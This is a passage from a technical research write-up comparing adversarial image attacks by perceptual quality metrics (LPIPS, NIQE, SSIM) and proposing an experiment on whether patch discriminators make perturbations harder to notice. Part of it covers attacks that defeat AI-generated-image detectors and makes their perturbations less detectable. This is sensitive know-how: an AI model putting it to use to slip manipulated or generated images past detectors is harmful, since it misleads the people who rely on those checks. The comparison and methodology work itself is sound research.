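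| Attack | How it tries to hide the perturbation | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS Attack | Model of just noticeable differences | 0.320 | 8.23 |
| TESSER | Smoothing of the perturbation | 0.162 | 5.32 |
| CAME | Maps of the regions that matter to classifiers | 0.156 | 6.40 |
| MDCSMEF with ST | Penalty on the largest change | 0.113 | 5.28 |
| OPS with ST | Penalty on the largest change | 0.042 | 4.83 |

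Most of the advantage of OPS with ST probably comes from OPS, since a stronger attack can reach 63% with a smaller budget. Adding ST to OPS at 16/255 on ResNet-50 improved LPIPS by only 12%, but here OPS with ST has about a quarter of CAME's LPIPS. Adding a patch discriminator to a weak generator could therefore improve its images considerably and still leave them worse than those of a stronger attack without a realism term.

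### When the metrics disagree

The choice of metric can change which method appears to be better. Dai and colleagues tried ST with three penalties on MI-FGSM:

| Penalty | Success rate | LPIPS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 0.289 | 13.08 |
| L∞ norm | 44.2% | 0.198 | 10.36 |
| L2 norm | 44.6% | 0.258 | 9.52 |
| L1 norm | 42.4% | 0.241 | 7.68 |

They chose the L∞ penalty, which has the best LPIPS of the three but the worst NIQE. They describe its success rate as the highest, although the L2 penalty's is slightly higher. LPIPS measures fidelity, while NIQE comes closer to measuring naturalness. On these figures, the L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of all the changes, is the best choice for an attacker who wants the image to pass as an ordinary photograph. That conclusion is tentative because the three penalties may not have been equally strong.

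The same distinction limits the claim that stronger attacks look worse at a given budget. At 16/255, the three strongest attacks (GRA, MDCSMEF and OPS) have a worse LPIPS than PGD, the weakest, but a better NIQE. They therefore look better by this measure of naturalness, even when their budgets are not adjusted.

Two fidelity metrics can also disagree. In the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, RFA had the best SSIM of all 24 attacks at 16/255 but the second-worst PSNR. They suggest that RFA makes smooth changes, which can be large without breaking up the picture's structure.

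Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) found another such case in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. The detectors they studied pass an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An image generator's autoencoder tends to rebuild that generator's images more accurately than real photographs, so a small reconstruction error suggests that an image is generated. The attack perturbs generated images to increase this error.

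They tested two variants. One changes the compressed version of the image as much as possible, and the other increases the LPIPS distance between the perturbed image and its reconstruction. In their comparison of image quality, both brought a detector down to about chance level at a budget of 3/255:

| Variant | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the compressed version | about 0.96 | about 0.24 |
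| Attack on the reconstruction error | about 0.96 | about 0.38 |

The two attacks have the same SSIM, but the attack on the compressed version has a clearly better LPIPS score. Their budgets and strengths are also about the same, so comparing them at equal success rates doesn't resolve the difference between the metrics.

LPIPS may exaggerate the difference. The attack on the reconstruction error follows the gradient of LPIPS, so it is likely to change the features that LPIPS measures more than it changes what people notice. The table shows the distance from the original, which the attack does not directly increase, but both distances depend on the same kind of features. In the same study, JPEG compression had low LPIPS values despite introducing significant artefacts. Without human viewers, it is hard to say which metric is more accurate.

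LPIPS values from different studies are also hard to compare. Yao reports median values no higher than 0.14 at a budget of 8/255, while Demchenko and colleagues report 0.24 and 0.38 at less than half that budget. The attacks differ, and the studies may have computed LPIPS with different networks or settings. A frontier is meaningful only if the researcher computes every point on it in the same way.

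### An experiment to isolate the patch discriminator

A researcher could find out what a PatchGAN contributes by training a generator once without a discriminator, once with a whole-image discriminator and once with a patch discriminator. The generator's architecture, attack loss, surrogate and training photographs would stay the same.

The two discriminators should also be as similar as possible, because a larger network might do better whatever the size of its regions. Spacing out the kernel weights would widen the regions without adding any weights. In the default pix2pix discriminator, placing the weights of the last two layers five positions apart would widen the regions from 70 to 262 pixels. With enough padding, the researcher could then keep only the central output as a single score for a whole 224 by 224 photograph.

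Each version would need a sweep over both the perturbation budget and the weight of the discriminator's loss. Some budgets should be large, because a tight limit leaves a discriminator little room to change the perturbation. The comparison has to match success rates rather than budgets, because the best result with a discriminator may come from a larger budget than the best result without one.

The budget used in training affects a generator's success even when the test budget is fixed. When Zhao and colleagues tested one generator design at 16/255, varying the training budget between 4/255 and 32/255 changed its success by about 25 points. This is a reason to retrain the generator for each budget, although training it once and clipping its output to different budgets, as they also did, would take less compute. A discriminator adds another reason to retrain, since one trained only on strong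 perturbations may not detect weak ones.

The version without a discriminator should get as much tuning as the version with one. If the researcher picks the best of 25 settings for one version and the best of 5 for the other, the first has more chances to look good by luck. The version without a discriminator could use an L2 penalty with an adjustable weight, which would also test whether the discriminator does more than shrink the perturbation. The researcher should choose the settings on one set of photographs and report results on another.

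Comparing attacks at unequal settings has misled researchers before. Zhao and colleagues compared DIM with VT, a later attack that adds random noise to the image before computing each gradient. VT scored higher, 68.6% to 65.4%, when it averaged gradients over 20 copies of the image and DIM used only one. When both used 20, DIM scored higher, 76.5% to 68.6%.

With five budgets, five weights and three versions, the researcher would train 75 generators. Training each three times from different random initializations, to measure the effect of chance, would bring the total to 225.

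The main result would be image quality at matched success rates, such as 50%, 70% and 90%, on models not used in training or to choose settings. If the patch discriminator's images were better than those of both other versions at the same success rate, it would have improved the trade-off. If the two discriminators did equally well and beat the L2 penalty, the benefit would come from having a discriminator, not from scoring patches separately. If neither beat the L2 penalty, a discriminator would achieve no more than a lower perturbation budget does, and would take more computation.

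The researcher should then train new detectors on the finished images of each version, mixed with clean photographs. Zhao and colleagues trained a similar network to tell which of the 24 attacks had produced an image. It was right 60% of the time on new images, compared with about 4% for guessing, and it identified the generator attacks perfectly. Those generators had no realism term, so it would be useful to measure how much harder their images are to identify after training against a patch discriminator. The network also never had to recognise clean images, as a practical detector would.

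Human viewers would judge naturalness from single images and fidelity from comparisons with the originals. Suppose that in the naturalness test they called 60% of the plain version's images altered and 50% of the patch version's. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 390 judgements per version, and more if each viewer judged many images, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

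Researchers have carried out several parts of this experiment separately:

| Part | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack with and without a patch discriminator | Face stickers by Li and colleagues | Faint perturbations of whole images |
| Patch and whole-image discriminators | Street scenes by Isola and colleagues | An attack |
| Sweep of the discriminator's weight | Dog photographs by Areia | A constant weight on the attack term |
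| Sweep of budgets at matched success | Dai and colleagues | A discriminator, and success on unseen models alone |
| Independent detector | Zhao and colleagues | Clean images, and generators with a realism term |
| Human viewers | AdvGAN's image pairs, and ratings by Zhao and colleagues | Versions with and without a discriminator |

A much smaller experiment would still be informative. Ten generators, five trained with a patch discriminator and five without, each at a different budget, would give two curves to compare. If the curves coincided across several metrics, the researcher would have good reason to doubt that the patch discriminator does more than a lower budget would, at least at the weight tested. If the curves were clearly separate, the larger experiment would be worth running.
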